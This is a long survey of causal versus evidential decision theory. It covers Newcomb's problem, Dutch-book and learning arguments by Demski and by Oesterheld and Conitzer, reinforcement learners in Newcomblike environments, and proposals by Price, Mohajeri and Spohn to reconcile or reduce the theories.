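Each extra unit of p adds 0.8 to her ex ante payoff, and the last column is 0.8 divided by the number of weighted decision points. (The original calculation gives the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8, which is slightly too low to meet the definition at this policy, but it also favours cooperating.)

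### Where the match breaks down

All four constructions fail if a small change in the agent's policy can produce a sudden change in a dependant. Suppose a demon gives an agent a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if and only if it predicted that her probability of drinking would be above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0, so the ex ante optimal policy is never to drink.

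If she expects to follow that policy, she knows that the wine is good, so drinking would gain her 1 if she is the real agent. If she is in the demon's position, nothing she does matters, because the real agent won't drink the wine whether or not it contains poison. She has a reason to drink and no reason not to, so under CDT she should drink, contrary to the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that every theory of self-locating belief has this problem if it meets two mild conditions. The first is that it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and treats her act as making that copy's act more likely. The second is that it gives no credence to situations with a prior probability of zero.

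The conflict disappears with a continuous version of the demon because the best policy changes. Suppose the chance of poison is 1,000 times her probability of drinking, levelling off smoothly as the chance of poison approaches 1. Her best policy is then to drink with a probability of about 1 in 202,000, which CDT permits.

The constructions also assume that the agent and her simulations randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither for free. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. With independent randomisation, she should toss a coin to choose a box, which gains her 50 cents on average. If her coin always lands the same way as the simulation's, any box she takes will be empty, and the ex ante optimal policy is to take neither.

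CDT can't recommend that policy. Whatever she expects the simulation to do, the box it is less likely to take holds $3 with probability at least one half, so paying $1 for it looks worthwhile if she is real. If she expects to take neither box and is the simulation, her choice makes no difference. Dropping the requirement of a stable policy doesn't help here either, because no beliefs about her own choice would lead her to decline.

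### Are the beliefs chosen to fit the act?

An obvious objection is that these beliefs are reverse-engineered. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. When they consider a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities from her source code instead of sampling her acts, they try modelling it by feeding her act straight into F. They reject this model partly because CDT might then not permit the ex ante optimal policy. A causalist who wasn't already trying to reach that policy would hardly count this against a belief.

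The beliefs can't depend on the payoffs, so the same credences have to justify the best policy however much money is in the boxes.

The agent also has an independent reason to think she might be the prediction. Perhaps whether she might be a given entity should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If so, and if the prediction is certain to match her act, she has as much reason to think she might be the prediction as to think she might be a copy. Requiring identical experiences would make the result depend on trivial details. For example, twins wearing different-coloured shoes could each tell who they were, so each would defect under CDT even though their choices still matched.

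But this reason is strongest for perfect predictors, and the theorems also cover many imperfect ones. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor reaches 80% accuracy using sources such as church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The paper argues that a CDT agent there should take both boxes, because nothing is simulating her. However, if she regards herself as typical of the town, her dependence function is F(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, and generalised generalised thirding permits only one-boxing. To justify one-boxing, she would need some credence that she is a prediction made from a membership list.

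The same method applies to the smoking lesion, because the definition of a dependant doesn't exclude genes. Using the earlier figures, suppose an agent who doesn't know whether she has the craving gives herself a 74% chance of having the gene if her policy is to smoke and a 26% chance if it is to abstain. If her gene has a weight of 1, she is equally likely to be herself or her gene. Smoking gains 10 if she is herself, but if she is her gene, it raises the chance of having the gene by 48 percentage points, an expected loss of 19.2. CDT then recommends abstaining by a margin of 4.6, half of EDT's 9.2.

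A defender could refuse to let the agent identify with a gene, since a gene doesn't reason or choose. That would restore CDT's usual advice to smoke, but the defender would have to decide which correlations count before assigning any credences, and the theorems provide no rule for doing so. The dependence function comes from what the agent's policy is evidence of, so if she accepts every such correlation, her self-locating beliefs bring back the evidence that CDT was meant to ignore.

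## Bets and learning as arguments that causal and evidential theory must agree

The theorems so far give conditions under which the theories agree. Demski set out to show the stronger claim that an agent whose causal and evidential values differ has made a mistake. In the introduction to his series of posts, *CDT=EDT?*, he recalls that in mid-2017 he began asking why he thought decision theory needed causality, and found grounds to reject each of his reasons. He then developed two arguments against a gap between U and V, one that a bookmaker can profit from the gap and another that the gap disappears as the agent learns from experience.

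### Demski's Dutch book

Philosophers use Dutch books, like the one against Sleeping Beauty, to argue that an agent's probabilities or decision rule are incoherent, because she could have worked out from what she already knew that the bets would guarantee her a loss. The bookmaker must therefore know nothing the agent doesn't, since losing a bet to someone who has already seen the result of a race doesn't show that she is irrational.

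Demski's bookmaker needs an act a that the agent might perform and for which U(a) and V(a) differ. Before she chooses, he sells her a bet B that is void unless she does a. If U(a) is higher than V(a), B pays U(a) − u, where u is the utility she actually gets from the original problem. If U(a) is lower, B pays u − U(a). As she chooses, he offers to buy B back for half what she paid.

In Death in Damascus, suppose that Death predicts the woman's act with 99% accuracy, even when she tosses a coin. If she follows CDT, she settles on fleeing with probability 0.449, at which point U(stay) = 4.5, although V(stay) = 0.1. The trades go as follows.

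1. Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays 4.5 − u if she stays. (She pays him if this is negative.) At this stage her choice is a future event like any other, so she uses ordinary conditional probabilities. If she stays, Death will almost certainly be there, and B will be worth 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4 on average. She has a 0.551 probability of staying, so B is worth about 2.42 to her now, and she buys it for 2.
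2. As she chooses, the bookmaker offers 1 for B. The sale is now part of her act, so she evaluates it causally. If she considers staying, she expects a utility of 4.5 from the original problem, which makes B worthless. If she considers fleeing, B is void. Either way she would rather have the 1, so she sells.
3. She has paid 2 and received 1. She has lost 1 whichever city she chooses and whether or not she survives.

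If she had kept B, she would have gained 0.42 on average. Her exact beliefs about Death don't matter at the second step, because keeping B and staying would give her 4.5 whatever happened, whereas selling it and going to whichever city looks better is worth at least 5.5 by her causal calculation. An agent who used V at both steps wouldn't sell B for 1 while planning to stay, because she would still value it at 4.4.

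The argument assumes that the act has a positive probability, since otherwise V(a) is undefined and nobody would pay anything for B. It also assumes that the agent prices bets by conditional probability before the choice and causally during it. The bets must leave the rest of the problem unchanged, so buying B must not change how likely she is to do a, and she must not think it influences what she will do. Bets can usually be made small enough for this, and Demski suggests multiplying the stakes by something like 0.001. The bookmaker needs to know only U(a), V(a) and the probability of a, all of which the agent knows too.

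A causalist can reject the first assumption. If the agent knows how she evaluates her options, she can work out which one she will choose, and the others then have probability zero. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian models, where an agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth and so should know her own act if she knows her source code. The Dutch book argument then requires only that U and V agree about the act she performs. They do in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who is certain that she will two-box values two-boxing at $11,000 under both theories. The theories disagree only about one-boxing, which she never does. Demski accepts this but points out that the causalist must give up the usual CDT treatment of Death in Damascus, in which the agent is not certain what she will do.

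The loss is also hard to guarantee when a malfunction is the only source of uncertainty. Demski's first version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, prompted an objection about a woman choosing between two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right path −10. A hit from a cosmic ray lowers her payoff by 1,000 and is almost the only thing that would make her go right, so U(right) is about −10 and V(right) about −1,010. If a bookmaker made the right path attractive enough for her to choose it, going right would no longer be evidence of a hit, and the gap between U and V that he hoped to exploit would disappear.

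Demski replied with bets too small to change her choice. If the chance of a hit is one in a million, she will pay a millionth of a unit beforehand for a bet that pays 2 if she is hit and goes right. As she chooses the left path, she will take the opposite side of that bet for a tenth of a millionth, since going left makes it void. She loses nine-tenths of a millionth. But this assumes that she makes the second trade even when a ray sends her right. If the ray controls the whole act, she may never make that trade, and she collects 2 on the first bet. The same difficulty arises if a random device sometimes overrides her choice. Demski answers that CDT is supposed to advise agents of every kind, including ones who sometimes act at random, and that it advises them to accept a losing package. That may be a fair criticism of CDT's advice, but the bookmaker is no longer guaranteed a profit.

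### Two boxes for a dollar each

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a simpler way to take a causalist's money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

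If he buys a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. An EDT agent declines, as does an agent who follows the ex ante optimal policy. A CDT agent reasons, as in the earlier game with two $1 boxes, that the contents are already fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take the first or second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would take neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

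In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that the predictor never gave her a chance at the million and that she made the best of a bad situation. That defence is weaker here because the buyer could have kept his dollar. He also changes his mind as soon as he has paid, since he can infer from his purchase that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Even an EDT agent would pay on Monday if he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller doesn't need to know what is in the boxes, because someone else could make the prediction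 and fill them.

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance, which counters the reply that a good causal decision maker would be unpredictable. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she expects him to leave. He expects to gain at least a cent, but loses about a cent on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost against human opponents, over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller can perfectly predict a deterministic computer program whose code she has read.

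If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, he can toss it to choose a box and gain 50 cents on average. CDT permits the toss when both boxes look equally good, but never requires it. The seller can also discourage it by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing would then cause the buyer to lose $1, so a CDT agent goes back to picking a box without the coin.

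Another reply is that theories shouldn't have to handle such strange cases, any more than a car has to work underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists themselves use to argue for CDT. The argument for two-boxing may also count against paying on Monday. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses the principle that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. A buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday knows that another sequence, refusing twice, would certainly leave him better off.

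A causalist could respond that EDT agents are also inconsistent over time, since in transparent Newcomb they would pay beforehand to bind themselves to one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that those agents change their minds because they see the boxes in between. In their own case, the prediction comes before both choices, and the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. But Conitzer's coloured rooms, described earlier, also guarantee a loss for certain EDT agents. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another sequence of choices where evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists, and argues that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases that favour each.

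Causalists could also modify their theory. They could require a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once the buyer knows he will make it, but without a coin none of the three options qualifies. If he knows that he will decline, each box is full with at least 75% probability, so buying looks better. If he knows which box he will buy, the other one looks better. He could instead follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which saves the $0.20. But if the seller makes only the Tuesday offer, he has no earlier choice to plan from and still buys a box.

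A rule of this kind also depends on irrelevant details. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box on Saturday, but only because she had to decide about the peppermint before the scan.

A more promising modification lets the buyer have several probability distributions instead of one. Under one distribution the first box is probably empty, and under another the second is. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, he declines both boxes. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. The drawback is that he may refuse both of two complementary bets, even though it seems one of them must be worth taking.

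Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. If they are right, CDT has to change, but it doesn't have to become EDT, because the cautious buyer avoids the loss and still disagrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent avoids the loss only if she treats her act as evidence about the prediction. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz attributes to some philosophers a view like Ramsey's, on which an agent regards her act as independent of the past. An EDT agent who held this view would calculate the same values as the CDT agent and buy a box too.

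### What experience can correct

The learning argument in Demski (2018), *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, uses repeated experience instead of a bookmaker. An agent repeatedly faces similar problems and compares what she expected from each act with what she got. Demski proposes that there should be no systematic way to correct her causal expectations. If she repeatedly does *a* and her payoff is always lower than U(*a*), she should lower U(*a*).

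His example is a game of matching pennies against an opponent who sees the agent's move first. The agent always gets 0, though the other move would have given her 1. A CDT agent who treats the opponent's move as fixed picks whichever side she least expects herself to pick. She therefore behaves almost randomly and keeps expecting 1/2 from either move, however often she gets 0. She would play even if she could get 1/4 by declining. (The post attributes this mistake to the EDT agent, evidently by a slip.) An EDT agent learns that either move yields 0 and takes the 1/4.

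A causalist can answer that a record of payoffs shows only what happened when the agent performed each act, whereas U is supposed to measure what the act would cause. The two can come apart whenever something else influences both the act and the payoff. Scientists deal with this by assigning treatments at random, and an agent can do the same with her own acts. Suppose she usually takes both boxes in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem but takes one box at random 1% of the time. What she learns depends on whether the predictor can foresee the random choices:

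| What the predictor foresees | Average payoff from one box | Average payoff from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Each act, with 99% accuracy, including random ones | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Only that she one-boxes 1% of the time, so he fills the box 1% of the time | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In the second row, her exploration works as an experiment, and V and U both favour two-boxing, as in the theorem about agents who know their own mixed strategy. Demski hoped that learning would justify that theorem's assumption that only the agent's strategy affects her act. In the first row, the predictor foresees her random choices, which contaminates the experiment. She learns to one-box if she goes by her record, but a causalist with the right causal graph would have predicted the same record and can still take both boxes. Experience doesn't refute his graph, but he has to reject Demski's principle by denying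 that U(a) should predict the payoffs on the rounds when he does a.

Demski models the principle on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted, including statements about what one's own program will do. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple programs trade shares that pay $1 if a given statement turns out to be true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor may lose some money to Dutch books while it learns, but it can't keep losing to the same simple strategy.

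An agent built on such an algorithm can evaluate acts by their conditional expectations, as in EDT, or by a separate set of causal expectations. Demski argues that the two should converge for a given act if the agent keeps performing that act as it learns, observes the payoffs, and corrects its causal expectations whenever an efficient rule would predict those payoffs better. He doesn't claim to have proved that rational agents must meet these conditions, and he says that none of his arguments is watertight. The first condition is a serious restriction, because an agent that believes an act could cause an irreversible disaster has good reason never to try it.

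Demski finds some further support in a theorem by Sam Eisenstat about logical-induction agents that don't envy other agents' sequences of acts. The theorem assumes that the payoff an agent expects before it knows what it will choose matches the payoff it expects from the act it selects. This holds if the agent's causal and conditional expectations agree. It also holds if the agent can predict its own act, or if the differences between the expectations happen to cancel out, so the theorem doesn't require agreement. An agent can't always predict its own act, for example when someone pays it less the more strongly it expected to do what it did.

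*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) reaches a more definite result with a different kind of learner, which must keep testing simple hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects and may reject them only because of their record. It learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem and generally agrees with EDT, though its behaviour is reasonable only in the limit. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, decision theorists have no formal account of where the conditional probabilities in such problems should come from. Learning from a record at least supplies these probabilities for acts the agent has tried.

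### Acts with vanishing probability

Neither bets nor experience can make the two theories agree about acts that an agent never performs. In XOR blackmail, for example, an EDT agent who gets the letter pays and expects no termites, while a CDT agent refuses and expects to have them. Each is right about what to expect given her own act, so neither has a forecast to correct, and they can go on behaving differently forever. (Demski's post has both agents expecting no disaster, which doesn't fit the usual version of the letter.)

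Jessica Taylor's conditional-oracle evidential decision theory (COEDT) defines V for such acts by using a series of agents who explore less and less. Each agent gives every act a positive probability, so all the conditional expectations exist, and their limit is the missing value. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees random acts with 99% accuracy, V(one box) is $990,000 however rarely the agent explores, and therefore also in the limit. If the predictor foresees only the agent's probability of one-boxing, ε, and fills the box with that probability, V(one box) is ε × $1,000,000, which falls to zero as ε does.

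The limit fills the gap in EDT's formula, but it doesn't show that a CDT agent's expectations have to match EDT's. Demski considers requiring CDT's choices to be the limit of what it would recommend to agents who explore, much as game theorists discard equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. He thinks this argument would have some force if someone gave a reason for the requirement. COEDT also leaves open what an agent would do after a very improbable act. In a sequence of choices, the limit may describe an agent who takes an unusual first step and then behaves absurdly, since the framework allows absurd behaviour with a vanishing probability.

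Asymptotic decision theory instead makes agreement a test that the agent's models have to pass. The agent has a finite list of models of how its choice determines its payoff, discards those that fit its experience poorly, and acts on the most promising of the rest. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) explains how this procedure can fail in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the opponent is a copy of the agent. In one of the agent's models, the copy always makes the same choice as the agent. In another, the opponent is an agent of the same kind, but its choice stays fixed when the agent considers different acts. Going straight looks best in the second model, because the opponent sometimes swerves. But the copy uses that model whenever the agent does, so both go straight and crash.

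The remedy is to test a model by comparing the payoff it predicts when an act is plugged in with the payoff the agent expects conditional on performing that act. The model passes if the difference, multiplied by the probability that the agent will use the model, approaches zero. The difference is weighted this way because conditional expectations are unreliable for things the agent almost never does. With this test, the average amount per round by which the agent falls short of one that takes the best act according to the true model approaches zero.

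The theorem requires that the true model is on the list and passes the tests. It also requires that the agent learns, on average, to predict its payoffs and the best response to the true model. In the known toy problems where the true model fails because U and V differ, an equally accurate model seems to pass. But there is no general proof of this, and guaranteeing that the true model passes is the largest obstacle to extending the result to a growing list of models. The result therefore assumes that causal and evidential expectations agree, and shows what an agent can achieve when they do.

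### Reinforcement learners

Studying reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can show which theory ordinary learners end up following. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate, in environments where rewards can depend on the program's policy as well as its acts. In the paper's practical example, careful driving may work well for a self-driving car when other drivers don't know how it will behave, but they may cut it off once they know that it always gives way.

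Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program's policy converges and its estimates become accurate in the limit, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses looks best given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy and fills the box with probability equal to the program's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. Always one-boxing would earn 10 every time, but two-boxing adds 5 under any fixed policy, so the program can converge only to two-boxing, which earns 5.

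Here the learners behave as CDT recommends, because the predictor foresees their policy but not their random choices. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor who forecasts the act itself, with a fixed accuracy, can be modelled as an ordinary environment. A standard learner would then learn to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learners chose the act with the highest expected utility in robot versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Learners that assign values to whole policies also tend to follow EDT. Whether a learner follows CDT or EDT therefore depends partly on what it estimates and partly on what the predictor can foresee.

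A program might never settle on a policy. If rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the program may be unable to reach it. In a symmetrical Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. A program that always takes the act with the highest estimated reward, apart from occasional exploration, never chooses this way, so its policy never converges.

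Softmax programs, which give better-looking acts a higher probability and become more decisive over time, sometimes do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem where dying in Aleppo is still worth 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs for each setting, the programs reliably found this policy if they became decisive slowly enough. But five runs kept oscillating in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores -10 and a win only 1, against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the program. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax programs never converge in this game.

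More recent work avoids the problem by evaluating policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that judges each policy by the worst environment it considers possible. In a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the threshold that Lewis's formula gives for these payoffs. However, the agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a program can calculate the ex ante optimal policy from the right model, but not that it could learn that model from experience.

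### A full box that nobody takes along with the thousand

In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, nobody ever sees the large box full and takes both boxes, so an agent can't learn what doing so would pay. Random exploration doesn't help, because the predictor leaves the large box empty on any round where the agent is going to take both, even as an experiment.

Demski considers a logical-induction agent in this position. Suppose its market starts with a rich trader who bets that taking both full boxes would be catastrophic. The agent one-boxes, sees a full box every time and gets $1,000,000. If the trader instead bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent plans to two-box. It then sees a full box only on rounds when it is about to explore by one-boxing, so it usually gets $1,000. The bets about taking both full boxes are never settled in either case, so neither trader loses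 money. Both agents become nearly certain that they one-box whenever they see a full box, even though the second plans to take both.

Other ways of exploring don't help. Under one rule that Demski often used, an agent must avoid any act it is almost certain to perform. An agent that expects to one-box when it sees a full box must then two-box, so the predictor never shows it a full box.

If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the agent sometimes sees a full box and takes both, but its record of payoffs after seeing a full box then favours two-boxing, the less profitable policy. A two-boxer loses money in the rounds when the large box is empty, and this record leaves those rounds out.

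Examples like this changed Demski's view of his project. In January 2019 he wrote that his Dutch book was an argument about consistency over time, because the agent buys a bet and then sells it back at a loss. But EDT agents are also inconsistent over time, as their behaviour in transparent Newcomb shows. He saw no good reason to condemn only the kind of inconsistency that affects CDT but not EDT. If a rational agent should never want to overrule her later choices, she should follow the policy that looks best from the start, as UDT recommends.

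Demski also thought that his earlier models had excluded a natural solution. In those models, the agent was certain of what she observed, so she couldn't see a full box and still suspect that she was in the predictor's simulation. If she can suspect this, two-boxing no longer has probability zero, and CDT or EDT can recommend one-boxing if she also has the right self-locating beliefs. Once he had allowed this suspicion here, he saw little reason to exclude it in counterfactual mugging, where the theories had seemed to disagree even though no act had probability zero.

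Demski couldn't say how an agent would learn to behave this way. UDT compares policies using a fixed prior, but a logical inductor keeps revising its probabilities as it computes, and he came to think that trying to freeze them into a fixed prior would probably fail. He saw two sources of evidence that the agent in transparent Newcomb wasn't using. It could run its own program on the input "both boxes are full" to learn what it would do, and it could notice that the large box is always empty on rounds when the answer is "take both". He had no algorithm that combined the two, and he later withdrew his support for the direction he had proposed. When he published the improved version of his Dutch book in 2020, he still held that causal and evidential expectations should agree, but he thought the most interesting problems would need an updateless theory that could also handle uncertainty about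 logic.

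## Whether agreement would make one theory a version of another

Even if Demski is right that a rational agent's causal and evidential expectations always agree, whether CDT and EDT are one theory depends on how the agreement comes about. Every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and this is a discovery about triangles because the two properties have different definitions. If someone redefined "equal sides" to mean "equal angles", the same sentence would be true by definition and would no longer express a discovery.

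The theorem about agents who know their own mixed strategy is a discovery of this kind, because it adds conditions on the agent without changing V or U. Huttegger's reconciliation also leaves both theories unchanged, and their recommendations come to agree through deliberation. Other proposals change what counts as a cause, or what a causal theory calculates. A good test of these proposals is whether a causalist and an evidentialist could still state their old disagreement after the change.

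The test is harder to apply because philosophers disagree about exactly what CDT is. Gallow points out that its earliest versions used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that a theory based on counterfactuals differs from CDT and is better, which Gallow denies. Yudkowsky and Soares use a formula general enough to cover all the theories. It weights each outcome by its probability in a hypothetical scenario where the agent takes action a, and the theories differ only in how they construct that scenario. In this sense they are all versions of expected utility theory, but theories can share the formula and still recommend opposite actions.

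### Explaining causation through evidence

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) proposes that CDT and EDT are the objective and subjective sides of the same thing, as chance and credence are. Price's model is Lewis's account of chance, which says that if you know a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident that it will. Lewis made an exception for people with direct evidence of the result, such as from a reliable crystal ball. Ned Hall suggested removing the exception, because if crystal balls work, the chances themselves are strange and credence should still follow them.

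Price does the same for causation by defining it so that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities in EDT's formula. Under this definition, Newcomb's problem is a case of strange causation, and causal and evidential dependence no longer differ in it.

A bet on a coin shows why he thinks Lewis needed something like this. Suppose an agent can take one of two free tickets before someone tosses a fair coin. The small ticket pays $100 on heads and the large one $150. A seer who is right 99% of the time says that the coin will land heads if she takes the small ticket and tails if she takes the large one. If she goes by the coin's chances, the small ticket is worth $50 and the large one $75. If she trusts the seer, they are worth $99 and $1.50.

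Lewis's exception lets the agent trust the seer, although her choice of ticket has no effect on the coin. Price argues that in such cases the exception amounts to recommending EDT, contrary to Lewis's own decision theory. Lewis's formula for U arguably contains the same tension. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act and the dependency hypothesis. Those probabilities can match the seer's prediction even if the agent is sure that the coin is fair whichever ticket she takes, and the formula then favours the small ticket.

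Price's account recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and two boxes in more realistic ones, so both sides have to give something up. He expects critics to call this a verbal trick, since renaming the theories can't make an irrational act rational. He replies that causal beliefs are supposed to matter to people making decisions, and a theory of causation should explain why. Lewis would not call anything "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain rational credence, and Price holds causation to a similar standard.

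A causalist can accept much of this about ordinary cases, where it changes nothing. But in the supernatural cases she can restate her view by saying that nothing she does now will change what is in the box. She can also explain that this matters because she wants to know what her act will bring about. To accept Price's definition, she would have to agree that what her act will bring about shouldn't guide her choice, which is what she and the evidentialist were arguing about.

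Evidentialists have often found causation metaphysically suspect and hoped to reduce or eliminate its role, as Vassend (2022) notes in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. On one such view, a causal graph is just a compact record of which variables carry information about which others. If an EDT agent's beliefs fit the graph and she conditions on everything that influences her decision, she gets the same advice as a CDT agent using that graph, even if she doesn't believe the arrows represent anything more than these informational relations.

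The obvious difficulty is that different graphs can fit the same probabilities. Suppose air pressure is high half the time and a barometer's needle agrees with it 90% of the time. These figures fit both an arrow from pressure to needle and one from needle to pressure. The evidentialist can answer by including the agent's decision. If the agent pushes the needle to "high" and still thinks there is a 50% chance of high pressure, her beliefs fit the first graph. If she now thinks the chance is 90%, they fit the second.

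This answer works for barometers because the decision to push the needle carries no other information about the pressure. In Newcomb's problem, the decision does carry information about the forecast. An evidentialist who infers causal arrows from the agent's conditional probabilities may draw one from the decision to the forecast, or draw arrows to both the decision and the forecast from some logical fact about the decision. A causalist will say that the graph has left out a common cause in the agent's past. She can accept that people learn about causes by experimenting and watching for correlations. But if she also accepts that causation is nothing more than this, the argument about Newcomb's problem becomes one about which arrows to draw, and is no closer to being settled.

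### Mohajeri's reduction

Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, offers a proof. Its target is a theory that Dorothy Edgington proposed in 2011, partly in response to Andy Egan's counterexamples to CDT. Edgington's theory weights each outcome C of an act A by the probability that A causes C, given that the agent does A:

P(A causes C | A)

EDT's weight is P(C | A), so the two theories give the same values if these probabilities are equal for every outcome. Mohajeri's argument for this has three premises:

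1. If A causes C and A happens, then C happens.
2. If A causes one component of a compound outcome C, and both A and C happen, then A causes C.
3. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't change the value of an act.

The first premise implies that P(A causes C | A) can't be higher than P(C | A). If every outcome is described in enough detail to include something the act causes, the second premise implies that A caused C whenever the agent does A and C happens. P(A causes C | A) therefore can't be lower than P(C | A) either, so the two are equal. The third premise extends this result to less detailed descriptions of the same problem.

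Mohajeri illustrates this with a version of the smoking lesion problem. A long life is worth 10, a short one is worth 0, and smoking adds 1 to either. The probability of cancer, which shortens life, is 60% for smokers and 20% for people who quit, entirely because of a gene. Smoking still causes the pleasure of smoking, so by the second premise it causes the compound outcome "a short life with the pleasure of smoking" whenever that outcome occurs. Edgington's theory then gives the same values as EDT:

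Smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Edgington wanted her theory to recommend smoking, and her own calculation gives 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. She reached these figures by considering only one component of each outcome. Smoking has no chance of causing a short life, so she gave a long life with smoking all the weight. Quitting has no chance of causing a long life, so she gave a short life without smoking all the weight. Mohajeri shows that the values depend on which component one picks:

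| Component considered | Smoking | Quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | 11 | 10 |
| Long life | 1 | 0 |

If we consider the same component for both acts, smoking is better by 1. But if we consider long life for smoking and short life for quitting, quitting is better by 10 to 1. Edgington's theory has no rule for choosing between these comparisons. She told Mohajeri by email that her calculation wasn't a proper way of averaging the outcomes, and that she hoped there was a proper way.

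A causalist would naturally reject the second premise. Smoking causes the pleasure but has no effect on how long the smoker lives, so it seems wrong to say that it causes the combination of the two. However, Edgington's theory still has a problem without this premise. If an act causes a compound outcome only when it causes every component, smoking causes neither of its possible outcomes. Both weights are then zero, so they no longer produce an average. Mohajeri turns this into a second argument that needs only the first premise. EDT's weights add up to 1 and Edgington's are never higher than EDT's, so hers can add up to 1 only if they are the same.

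The causalist does better not to condition on the act. In ordinary CDT, the probability of cancer is the same number p for both acts, because neither affects it. Smoking is then worth 11 − 10p and quitting 10 − 10p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is. Conditioning on the act brings back the evidence about the gene that CDT leaves out. Mohajeri's argument therefore shows that one hybrid of the two theories reduces to EDT, but it does not affect standard CDT.

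The argument for this collapse assumes that every act has some influence on the world, however trivial. Mohajeri concludes that Edgington's theory can't evaluate an act that might have no influence, while EDT still can.

### Putting the prediction downstream of the decision

Other philosophers keep the causal form of CDT but change its account of what the agent controls. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character affects both the forecast and her act, so setting the act leaves the forecast unchanged.

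In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. His "reflexive" models include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act. In such a model, the mental state that leads to one-boxing can also lead the predictor to fill the box. If the agent evaluates that state instead of the act alone, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Spohn applies the same approach to the toxin puzzle, where a billionaire offers a large reward for intending at midnight to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. The reward depends only on the intention, so after midnight there seems to be no reason to drink.

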